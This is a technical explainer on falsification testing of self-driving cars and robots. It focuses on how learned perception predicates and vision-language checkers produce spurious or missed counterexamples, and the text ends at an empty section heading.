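# False counterexamples when testing tools search against learned perception predicates

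## How a falsifier works and where a learned predicate enters

Falsification is a way to test software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and robots. An engineer writes a specification, which is a condition the machine must meet, and a program called a falsifier searches simulated situations for one in which the machine violates it. A situation that the falsifier reports as a violation is called a counterexample. Verification aims to prove that no violation exists, which is usually infeasible for a car with neural networks in its software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none does not prove that the machine always meets its specification.

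In most falsifiers, the specification is arithmetic on quantities that the simulator computes exactly, such as positions and speeds. Some conditions can't be checked this way, either because nobody can write them as a formula over coordinates or because the test runs on recorded video without coordinates. An engineer may then train a neural network, called a learned predicate, to determine from images whether the condition holds. The network's mistakes are a new source of error in the search, since they can make the falsifier return a scenario in which nothing dangerous happened or discard one in which something dangerous did.

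### The search loop

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is approaching a pedestrian standing in its lane. A camera films the road, a neural network detects people in the images, and a controller brakes when the network reports one. The car must always stay more than 5 metres from the pedestrian. The system under test is the whole car, including the camera, the neural network and the controller. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses nearly the same example, with a stopped vehicle in place of the pedestrian.

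To test this car, a falsifier needs the specification, a simulator, a list of scenario parameters with a range for each, and an optimiser. The simulator computes how the scene unfolds and draws what the camera would record. The parameters are the car's starting speed, its starting distance from the pedestrian, the brightness of the scene and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. The optimiser chooses which parameter values to try next.

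In each round of the search, the optimiser proposes a set of parameter values, and the simulator runs the scenario and records a trace, which is the state of the scene at each time step. A monitor compares the trace with the specification and computes the robustness, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. The optimiser uses that number to pick the next set of values. The search ends when the robustness falls below zero or the search reaches its limit on the number of simulations.

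The search is feasible because it varies parameters rather than pixels. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's example implies 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and almost all of them are noise. A search over half a dozen parameters stays within images that look like roads.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Engineers usually write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it. Its smallest unit is a predicate, a yes-or-no condition that compares a number with a threshold. Larger formulas grow out of predicates by a short grammar, in which φ and ψ stand for any formulas already built:

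φ ::= h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and ψ | always[a,b] φ | eventually[a,b] φ

Here x(t) is the state of the scene at time t, h is a function that turns the state into a number, and a and b are the start and end of a time window. The full language also has an "until" operator, from which "always" and "eventually" can be defined. Operators can be nested. For example, a property in a later paper by Maler and Ničković requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay below 1 for at least 300.

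A bare verdict of true or false would tell the optimiser little, since nearly every early run is a pass. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, dealt with this in 2009 for a closely related logic, by giving each formula a numerical value. The version now standard for signal temporal logic, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out in full, has one rule for each line of the grammar:

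- The robustness of a predicate h(x(t)) ≥ 0 is h(x(t)) itself, the margin by which the condition holds.
- The robustness of "not φ" is the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- The robustness of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values.
- The robustness of "always φ" is the lowest value that φ takes in the window.
- The robustness of "eventually φ" is the highest value that φ takes in the window.

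For "always keep more than 5 m", h is the distance minus 5. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead, and the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. In run A the car starts to brake after 1 second. In run B something delays the brakes until 1.6 seconds. A monitor that samples once a second gets these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
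|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 30 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Run A, distance minus 5 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 30 | 20 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Run B, distance minus 5 | 25 | 15 | 5.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The robustness is the lowest margin in each run. It is 5 for run A and −1 for run B, so run B is a counterexample. A run with a delay of 1.3 seconds would end 7 metres from the pedestrian, with a robustness of 2. Each extra tenth of a second of delay therefore reduces the margin by a metre, and an optimiser can use the results of a few scenarios to steer the search towards longer delays long before it finds a violation.

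The result also depends on the requirement's time window. In a benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaked at 119.6 inside the window and exceeded 120 shortly afterwards. Its robustness was about 0.4, so it satisfied the requirement.

### The tools

Breach, a Matlab toolbox hosted by Verimag, monitors formulas of signal temporal logic and searches for violations with a choice of optimisation algorithms. S-TaLiRo, another Matlab toolbox, dates from 2011. In *S-TaLiRo*, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues tested it on a heating model with ten rooms, each with a minimum temperature, and found a violation with a robustness of −0.429. If S-TaLiRo runs out of time without finding a violation, it returns the run with the lowest robustness, which an engineer can inspect as a near miss.

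Both tools were developed for control software whose inputs are a few numerical signals. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a Python toolkit for systems that contain neural networks, particularly those with cameras. Users describe the system's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program can place one car on the centre line of a turning lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind a third, with the exact positions chosen at random. A single program defines a distribution over concrete scenarios, and VerifAI draws test cases from it and can use the results to guide later draws (*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, 2021). *Scenic* (2020) reports industrial case studies on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and on Apollo, an autonomous driving platform.

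For years, falsifiers used general numerical methods as their optimisers, such as the Monte Carlo and ant-colony searches in S-TaLiRo. Later tools added Bayesian optimisation and learned approximations of the system that take less compute to run. In 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser instead. It ranked first on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications and falsified six of them on the first simulation in every run.

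A better optimiser gets to low robustness sooner. Whether low robustness means danger depends entirely on how the monitor computes it.

### What changes when a network computes the predicate

VerifAI accepts ordinary executable code as a monitor, so an engineer can put a neural network in the monitor without changing anything else in the tool. In the running example, the monitor would use a network to estimate the distance to the pedestrian from each camera frame, then subtract 5 from the estimate. The formula and the rules for computing robustness stay the same, but h now depends on the network's estimate instead of the true distance in the simulated scene.

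In run A, the car stops safely at 10 metres. If the network gets four of the five samples right but estimates 4.5 metres at 2 seconds, where the true distance is 12.5, the lowest margin becomes −0.5 and the falsifier returns a safe run as a counterexample. The falsifier misses run B only if the network is wrong at both 3 and 4 seconds, since either sample alone would fail the run. Under an "always" specification, one bad frame can therefore create a violation, while hiding one takes an error at every violating sample. The reverse is true of "eventually", which takes the highest value, so one bad frame can make a failed run pass.

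Missed violations can still be common. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 3 seconds will quite likely fail at 4 seconds too, because the coat is still dark.

Many learned predicates return a class rather than a distance. If the network gives a probability p that a pedestrian is within 5 metres, the engineer can use 0.5 − p as the margin, which has the right sign but is not in metres. If the network gives only yes or no, the robustness takes two values and the optimiser has no slope to follow. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues met a similar difficulty without a learned predicate. Several of their specifications concern the selected gear, which takes whole-number values, so the robustness changes only in steps. On two of these specifications, their falsifier found no counterexample in ten runs. This difficulty gives engineers a practical reason to use the network's confidence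 score, even though the score was not designed to measure safety.

### Three places where a model can be wrong

The most obvious place for a learned predicate to enter is the car's own perception. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues had a simulated car steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones, with a neural network estimating the distance to the cones. Their falsifier found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. This is a real counterexample because the perception that failed is part of the car.

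Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, who split the search between the image classifier and the rest of the car, report a similar case. With a starting speed of 25 miles per hour, a starting distance of 40 metres and a misclassified picture, the robustness was −24.60. Their specification used the simulator's own value for the distance, so the misclassification could affect what the car did but not how the specification judged it.

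The second place is the checker, meaning whatever decides that a run violated the specification, including any learned predicate it uses. The same network could make the same mistake on the same image in either the car or the checker, but correcting it would have different effects. Correcting the network in the car would make the car brake earlier, while correcting it in the checker would change the verdict but not the car's behavior.

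The simulator is also a model, so it may give the tyres too little grip or draw a pedestrian in a way no real camera would record. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that driving software under test sometimes accelerates too slowly or too quickly, which can lead to wrong conclusions about how well it copes with critical situations.

### Hazards and verdicts

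A hazard occurs when the actual state of the scene (the ground truth) violates the intended safety condition. The checker can flag or pass a run whether or not it contains a hazard, so there are four combinations.

| | Checker flags the run | Checker passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Correct alarm | Missed hazard |
| No hazard | False alarm | Correct pass |

False alarms and missed hazards are both checker errors, but engineers are more likely to notice false alarms. The tool outputs the runs it flags, and someone looks at them. Most passed runs go unread, so engineers find a missed hazard only if they look for it.

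Li and colleagues call the two ways a test can mislead "false rejection" and "false acceptance", but these terms do not match the table exactly. Their main example of false rejection is a test that the vehicle could not have passed within its normal capabilities, for example because another car cut across its path at the last moment. The collision is real and the checker is right to report it, but it is wrong to conclude that the vehicle is defective. False acceptance includes tests so easy that a pass means nothing. For example, a car that reaches a green light without needing to change speed may be driving well or recklessly, and the test does not show which.

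### Why a run gets flagged

A flag can have at least five causes. The table gives an instance of each from the running example.

| Cause | Example | Hazard? | Spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fault | The car detects the pedestrian in time, and the controller brakes too late | Yes | No |
| Perception fault | The car's network misses the pedestrian, and the car brakes too late | Yes | No |
| Checker error | The car stops 10 m away, and the checker's network estimates 4.5 m | No | Yes |
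| Simulator artefact | A software fault moves the pedestrian 8 m in one time step, into the car's path | Yes, in the simulation | Yes |
| Scenario no system could survive | The pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car at 10 m/s | Yes | Yes |

"Planning fault" here means a fault anywhere downstream of perception. *MoDitector* (2025), which describes a testing tool for autonomous driving, separates faults in prediction, planning and control by replacing each module's outputs with correct ones.

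A counterexample is spurious when it contains no hazard attributable to the system under test. Counterexamples caused by planning or perception faults are not spurious, because the planner and the perception network are parts of the car and a better car would have avoided the hazard. A false alarm from the checker is the simplest spurious case, since there is no hazard.

In both the simulator artefact and the scenario that no system could survive, the simulator records the car coming too close. They still count as spurious because the violation is not attributable to the system under test. At 10 metres per second, with the braking assumed above, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car will stop at most 2 metres away, however good the software. Li and colleagues argue that most methods built around critical scenarios ignore what the vehicle can physically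 do and so produce tests that no system could pass.

Whether the scenario was survivable has to be judged from the moment the system takes control, not from the moment the pedestrian appears, because the car may have been going too fast already. If the car chose to pass a row of parked vans at 10 metres per second, and a slower approach would have left room to stop, then the scenario was survivable and the fault lies in planning. If the falsifier set that speed as a starting condition and the pedestrian stepped out at once, the car had no chance to approach more slowly.

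Some simulator artefacts are borderline cases. A renderer may draw the pedestrian with a strange texture that causes the car's network to miss the pedestrian. This is a perception fault inside the simulation, but an engineer can learn very little from it about how the network performs on the road unless real cameras sometimes produce similar images. The record of the run doesn't show whether they do.

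How often a flag misleads will vary between set-ups, but one recent audit shows why flags need checking. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, an automated tester for driving software, of which 169 triggered at least one failure check. A manual audit found 13 of the 169 whose failure labels differed from the tool's own records and marked another 19 as uncertain. Nearly a fifth of the flags were therefore wrong or doubtful as descriptions of what had happened. The audit examined which failures had occurred, not what caused them, so these figures do not give a rate of spurious counterexamples.

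### Where the term comes from

The term "spurious counterexample" is older than learned predicates and comes from model checking, a technique that explores every state a program or circuit can reach. Large designs have too many states for this, so engineers check an abstract model that merges many states into one. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the abstract light can stay in "go" for ever, because the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The model checker then reports a counterexample in which the light never turns red again. The real light cannot behave this way, so Clarke and colleagues call the counterexample spurious.

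"Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement" tests each abstract counterexample against the original design. If the counterexample is spurious, the method splits the merged state that allowed it and checks again. Kurshan had already used counterexamples to refine models in an earlier technique called localization reduction. Clarke and colleagues made the loop automatic and finer-grained. After three refinements, their method found a subtle error in a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches.

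Researchers in falsification have since borrowed the term in a sense close to this one. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the system, because searching the imitation takes less computation. When they use the neural network, they rerun each violation they find on the actual system. If it does not recur, they call it spurious, exclude it and search again.

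In both of these uses, the error is in the stand-in for the system. When a learned predicate misfires, the system under test itself ran in the simulator and the trace correctly records what it did, but the predicate's verdict on that trace is wrong. Clarke and colleagues build their abstract models to allow every behaviour of the original and usually some extra ones, so if the abstract model satisfies the specification, the real design does too. A learned predicate can be wrong in either direction, so a pass carries no such guarantee. Running a counterexample on the real system exposes a bad abstraction or a bad imitation, but rerunning it under the same learned checker will, if the simulator is deterministic, produce the same images and the same wrong answer.

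## Choosing what the predicate reads: simulator state, the vehicle's own perception, or a separate network

A checker that evaluates "a pedestrian is within 5 metres" can get the pedestrian's position from the simulator's own record of the scene, from the list of objects that the car's perception software has detected, or from a separate network run on the camera images. These sources have different errors, and it matters a great deal whether the checker errs on the same scenes as the car.

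In one run of the emergency-braking example, the car's network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, and the car passes 1 metre away. In a second run, the car drives past a life-size poster of a person, and its network correctly ignores the poster.

| The predicate reads | Dark coat (hazard) | Poster (no hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Flags the run | Passes the run |
| The car's own perception | Passes the run: a missed hazard | Passes the run |
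| A separate network | Flags the run if it detects the pedestrian | Flags the run if it takes the poster for a person: a false alarm |

### Simulator state

A conventional simulator stores the position and size of every object, so a geometric condition can be checked without a network. *MoDitector*, for example, computes the distance between the car's bounding box and every other object's box at each time step, and reports a collision if the smallest distance is zero. Darkness, glare and clothing colour do not affect the result.

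Exact data do not help if the formula expresses the wrong condition. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots and describes one system whose developers analysed its failed runs. In about a quarter of them, the success condition was missing from the robot's instruction, or the predicate contradicted the instruction. The same problem arises in driving. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines EPDMS, a widely used score that combines fixed rules on collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. EPDMS heavily penalises a car that moves into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone, although a sensible human driver would do the same. A falsifier that minimised such a score would return the manoeuvre as a violation.

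A requirement like "drives reasonably in this situation" is hard to write as arithmetic on coordinates. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that robustness is generally limited to continuous signals and that computing it requires domain knowledge.

Outside a conventional simulator, there may be no state to read. A recorded drive contains video and perhaps lidar (laser distance measurements). Human annotators have to add the positions of other road users afterwards, and they make mistakes. A neural scene reconstruction is a model fitted to such a recording that can render the scene from new viewpoints. It reproduces how the scene looked, but the positions of objects still have to come from annotations or a detector. Video from a generative model has no underlying list of objects.

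### The vehicle's own perception

The car already computes a list of detected objects to drive, so a checker can read that list without extra computation in simulation, on recordings or on the road. The list is reliable enough to expose a planning fault in which the car detects a pedestrian but drives too close, because the pedestrian is on the list and the measured distance falls below the 5-metre minimum.

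If a perception fault leaves the pedestrian in the dark coat off the list, the predicate "a pedestrian is within 5 metres" is false at every time step, and the run passes. The fault also misdirects the search, which is worse than one wrong verdict. With no pedestrian on the list, the checker has to use some default distance, such as the sensor's maximum range. Robustness is then highest in the runs where the car misses the pedestrian, so the optimiser moves away from dark coats and towards scenes that the network handles well.

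Phantom detections cause the opposite error. If the network reports a pedestrian 4 metres ahead on an empty road, the checker flags the run. The car has a perception fault, but with no pedestrian there is no hazard under this specification.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler failure in a fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors on an Uber test vehicle had detected the pedestrian, but the perception software did not settle on one object class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. A predicate that checked for an object of class "pedestrian" would have depended on the same unstable class. But the instability was visible in the software's output, so a checker can look for it without knowing what was on the road.

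### Consistency checks without ground truth

Dokhanchi and colleagues developed timed quality temporal logic in 2018 to express checks on detector output. Signal temporal logic is a poor fit for this output because each formula refers to a fixed set of signals, while the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (2021) gives this as the reason for a logic that can refer to any number of objects in a frame.

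Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give a worked example. If the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, then for the next 5 frames it should still classify that object as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6. In a lightly simplified notation:

always x. for every id in frame x: (class(x, id) = cyclist and prob(x, id) > 0.7) → always y. (x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → class(y, id) = cyclist and prob(y, id) > 0.6)

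The "x." stores the current frame number so that later parts of the formula can refer to it. "For every id in frame x" covers every object detected in that frame, and id is the label the software uses to track one object over time. The inner part then looks up the same id in each frame from x to x + 5.

Fainekos and colleagues applied this requirement to the output of SqueezeDet, an object detector, on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. SqueezeDet detected no cyclist in frames 84 and 85, which violated the requirement. They also give a relaxed version that accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. This version suits a car that only has to stop for whatever is in front of it, because mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian matters less than losing the object.

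A violation shows that the detector's outputs are inconsistent with one another under the requirement, but not which frame is wrong. Possibly no frame is wrong, because a cyclist may have ridden behind a van. The tracking software may also have given the same cyclist a new id. A violation does not by itself show that there was a hazard. In one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' examples, the frames are 0.04 seconds apart, so losing an object for two frames delays braking by at most 0.08 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 0.8 metres in that time.

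A pass is even weaker evidence. The formula covers only objects that the detector has reported, so a pedestrian it never detects cannot cause a violation. A detector that classifies a postbox as a pedestrian in every frame also passes. Nor does the 0.7 rule apply to an object whose probability stays below that threshold. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a KITTI sequence in which SqueezeDet reclassifies a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame, and their data for the second frame include a cyclist with a probability of only 0.57. They also formulate a stricter requirement that each new object receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears.

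The original logic cannot express where objects are relative to each other, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues combined it with a logic of regions, in which a formula can take the overlap of two bounding boxes or compare their areas. With the resulting Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, an engineer can require that no object jumps across the image between frames, or that a detected car's box overlaps its own earlier position by at least 10% for at least three frames. An engineer can also require that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. This last check can catch errors that a check on a single sensor's output would miss, because a phantom object in empty space returns no laser pulses.

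Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their monitor on the human-made labels in public driving datasets, treating them as a perception system's output, and found inconsistent labels. An engineer who uses human-made labels as ground truth for recorded drives can first check them the same way.

### Specification networks

Without simulator state, the checker needs its own way of detecting pedestrians to catch one whom the car never detects. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) develops this idea for verification. It starts from the rule that a car must decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears in the front camera. To write this rule as a formula over pixels, an engineer would have to describe every possible stop sign in every position, shape and orientation, and anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

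Their solution uses two networks. Network f is the one under test, which takes a camera picture x and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". Network g is a specification network, trained only to output "yes" if the picture contains a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The rule becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues write such rules in a Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, NESAL, in which each property has a condition on the inputs, a list of network computations and a condition on the results:

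{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first part of the property requires both networks to receive the same picture, the middle part stores their outputs, and the last part relates those outputs to each other. To check the property, the tool writes an equation for each neuron in both networks, giving its output in terms of the previous layer's outputs. It adds the input condition and the negation of the final condition, then passes everything to a constraint solver. Any solution includes a picture that violates the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for every possible picture. A falsifier has no such solver and can only try pictures one by one, but it uses g in the same way.

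Suppose the tool returns a picture for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs "accelerate". If the picture shows a stop sign half hidden by a branch, f is wrong and the counterexample is real. But if it shows a red octagonal café sign, f is right to keep going, and the counterexample is spurious because g is wrong. In both cases, the solver has established only that f and g disagree in the way the formula forbids, so someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the counterexample is real.

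Agreement between the two networks doesn't prove safety either. If both miss the half-hidden sign, g outputs "no", so the "if" part of the rule is false and the rule holds automatically. If the specification network g always output "no", every f would pass. Even a complete proof therefore shows only that f decelerates for every picture that g recognises as a stop sign.

Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train the specification network g on different data from f, the network being tested, and preferably to give it a different architecture and training settings. If both networks learned from the same sunny photographs, both may fail at dusk. Xie and colleagues also suggest that researchers could share specification networks in public repositories and that regulators or certification bodies could supply them. A car maker would then not be checking its network against one it had trained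 itself, though whoever supplied g would still have to measure g's errors.

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the first ten of the 43 classes in a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. Testing 220 settings on each dataset, five times with different networks, gave 2,200 verification tasks. Of the 220 settings, 200 concern a single property with varying thresholds, so the total overstates the variety of the tasks.

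| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs class c | 28 × 28 pixels; counterexamples, apart from one timeout | 16 × 16 pixels; proved for every network |
| If an image resembles the training data and f assigns it to class c, f does so by a set margin | 14 × 14 pixels; counterexamples for all | 16 × 16 pixels; counterexamples for all |
| The outputs of f and g differ by no more than a small tolerance | 28 × 28 pixels; counterexamples for all | 16 × 16 pixels; counterexamples for all |

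Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising. They believe the traffic-sign networks satisfied the first property because the images were very small. The networks were tiny too, with one or three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each. The experiments show that the method works in principle, but at a much smaller scale than a driving system.

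The last row of the table is directly relevant to falsification. In every task, the solver found an input on which two networks trained for that task differed by more than the tolerance. Two networks that agree on nearly all ordinary images will still disagree on some input, and a search that rewards disagreement is a good way to find it.

Many such inputs are meaningless. Xie and colleagues checked the second property on digits without its requirement that the image resemble the training data, and the counterexamples they inspected were mostly random noise. Not one looked close to a real digit. To exclude noise they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and usually reconstructs other images badly. The property then takes this form, in which a is the autoencoder, d measures the difference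 between two images, ε is a tolerance and P is the original property:

if d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x))

With this condition, an image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly cannot be a counterexample. The two examples that Xie and colleagues show with the condition look like digits. But the autoencoder is also learned and can be wrong. It may reconstruct an odd image well, or a rare but real one badly. Noise is less of a problem for a falsifier that renders its images from scene parameters, but the same test could still pick out rendered frames that are far from g's training data, where there is little reason to trust g's output.

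Kapoor (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, objects to using extra networks to turn images into named conditions such as "stop sign present", because these networks are often brittle and what they detect may differ from what the engineer meant. Kapoor's logic instead defines predicates directly on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image, and calibrates the predicates on data. The meaning of a predicate still depends on a trained network, but Kapoor reports strong agreement with ground truth in several simulated or physical robot-manipulation settings.

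### Vision-language models as checkers

A specification network needs labelled training images for each condition, but an engineer can give a vision-language model images and ask in ordinary language whether the car hit the pedestrian. The answers can also be inputs to a temporal formula. In *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025), a vision-language model labels the frames of a video, and a model checker computes the probability that the video satisfies a temporal-logic specification. *FVScore* (2026) assigns each condition in the formula to a particular tool, and some tools process sound.

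Sun and colleagues measured how well such models separate reasonable from unreasonable driving. Human annotators labelled short clips of human driving, and the test set contained 1,083 two-second windows, 23.3% of them failures. The main measure was AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, which is 50 for random guessing.

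| Checker | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 48.59 |
| Gemini 3.1, asked directly | 56.61 |
| EPDMS, fixed rules | 57.67 |
| DriveJudge-8B | 78.90 |

GPT-5.4 also had an accuracy of 76.71% at one threshold, about the same as the 76.7% a checker would score by calling every clip reasonable. Sun and colleagues chose clips in which the rules gave human driving low scores, so the EPDMS figures come from a test that is deliberately hard for rules and does not represent ordinary traffic.

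DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to decide which rules apply in a situation and ordinary code to compute whether the car kept to them. In the construction-zone example, the model drops the lane-keeping rule, but the code still checks for a collision. With the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, this approach reached an AUC of 77.95, against 68.67 for a fine-tuned model that gave the score directly. The code requires object positions and lane maps, so the approach suits a conventional simulator better than raw video. In such a simulator, a falsifier can compute distances from the simulator state and use the learned model only for the part of the condition that nobody can specify in code.

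Most of the other measurements come from robot arms. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts at manipulation tasks from 14 public sources and tested whether 13 models could tell if each attempt had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but came close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. None exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. These results are discouraging for collision checks, where a scrape and a near miss may differ by only a few pixels.

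The models tested in *FailBench* tend to mistake failure for success, a bias that would make a falsifier miss hazards. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The output of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in the comparison, described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464.

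Other tests found the opposite error, with models reporting things that were not there. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) had models classify why simulated robot runs succeeded or failed, and the best average accuracy was about 52%. When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often reported contact and an attempted grasp, and Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026) lists similar mistakes on traffic video, without giving rates. Its system sometimes picked a near-miss frame as the moment of impact in sideswipes, and sometimes reported a second vehicle in single-vehicle accidents. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a vision-language checker errs consistently in either direction, including the safe one.

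Fine-tuning a model to detect failures does not reliably help. All five specialised detectors in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were built from, although the gap was negligible for two of them. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the runs were failures. On a balanced sample, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

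Asking several models doesn't help much either. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. The gain was small even though, for an average pair of models, both misjudged only 28% of the attempts that at least one misjudged, which suggests that a vote could remove many errors. If we exclude two models that answered "failure" to nearly everything, the other eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts, so their errors were not independent despite their different developers and training data.

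Giving the model a better picture was somewhat more effective. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the region that decided the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. A simulator can go further by rendering a close-up for the checker from a camera the real car doesn't have.

Newer models may be much better. In *RUIBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged robot tasks from the final camera images and confirmed 95.4% of the tasks that one AI agent had truly completed and 98.7% of those that another had. These figures cover 23 tasks with a visible outcome and exclude six others, such as playing a tune, because the final image did not show whether the robot had succeeded. They also count only completed tasks, so a checker that accepted every run would score 100%.

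A model's verdict may not depend on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models on driving questions and found that they made confident decisions with no image and reacted little to changes in the scene's weather. An engineer can easily repeat the first test by giving the checker blank frames. If it still reports that the car kept a safe distance, the answer came from the wording of the question.

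### When the simulator is a generative model

Some developers now test driving software in generative world models, which have no simulator state for a predicate to read. A generative world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's chosen movement. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes one that produces video for seven cameras frame by frame, while the driving software responds to each frame. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports collision rates for driving policies over 1,000 scenes in this kind of simulation.

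Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that testing a car in a world model reverses the usual order of trust. In ordinary simulation, a trusted simulator tests an unproven car, but a world model is itself an unproven network, and there is no recording to check its invented futures against. Reconstructions are less affected because an engineer can compare them with the original recording. World models also learn mostly from logs of normal driving, which contain few unusual manoeuvres. A falsifier searches for unusual situations, so it tends to push the world model to where its predictions have the least support.

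Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model:

- At level 0, the video looks realistic and stable.
- At level 1, different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different futures.
- At level 2, the developers declare the conditions and the length of run for which the predictions hold, and the simulator refuses anything outside them.
- At level 3, a failure can be traced either to the simulator or to the driving software.
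- At level 4, results in simulation match results in reality within the declared conditions.

They would count a verdict as evidence of safety only at level 4. They applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, and the model with better image quality was worse at following the car's actions. Image quality is therefore a poor guide for choosing a falsifier's world model.

A collision may produce no visible impact in generated video. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) shows examples in which the camera passes through a closed door, or approaches a fuel pump and then drifts back along its path. If a generated car can pass through a pedestrian in the same way, there will be no impact for a checker to detect, however accurate it is.

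Artefacts can also mislead the checker about what did happen. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o scored generated videos of robot tasks less reliably when it also saw the view from the robot's wrist, where the generated images had more faults. A checker can be instructed to penalise specific faults, but only those that someone has already noticed. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) lists three in its checker's instructions: objects that move without being touched, objects that keep moving after the robot lets go, and sudden jumps to the finished state.

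*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, concludes that a generated run needs two judgments, one on whether the task succeeded and one on whether the video is faithful. VeoEval, a project in the survey, has a person judge success. Automated scores can come close to human ones. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a fine-tuned model gave the same score as human raters on 87.8% of more than 5,000 generated videos. But the raters had only the generated video to go by, while the outcome that matters is what the real robot would have done, which has not been recorded for an invented scene.

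## Estimating how many counterexamples will be false

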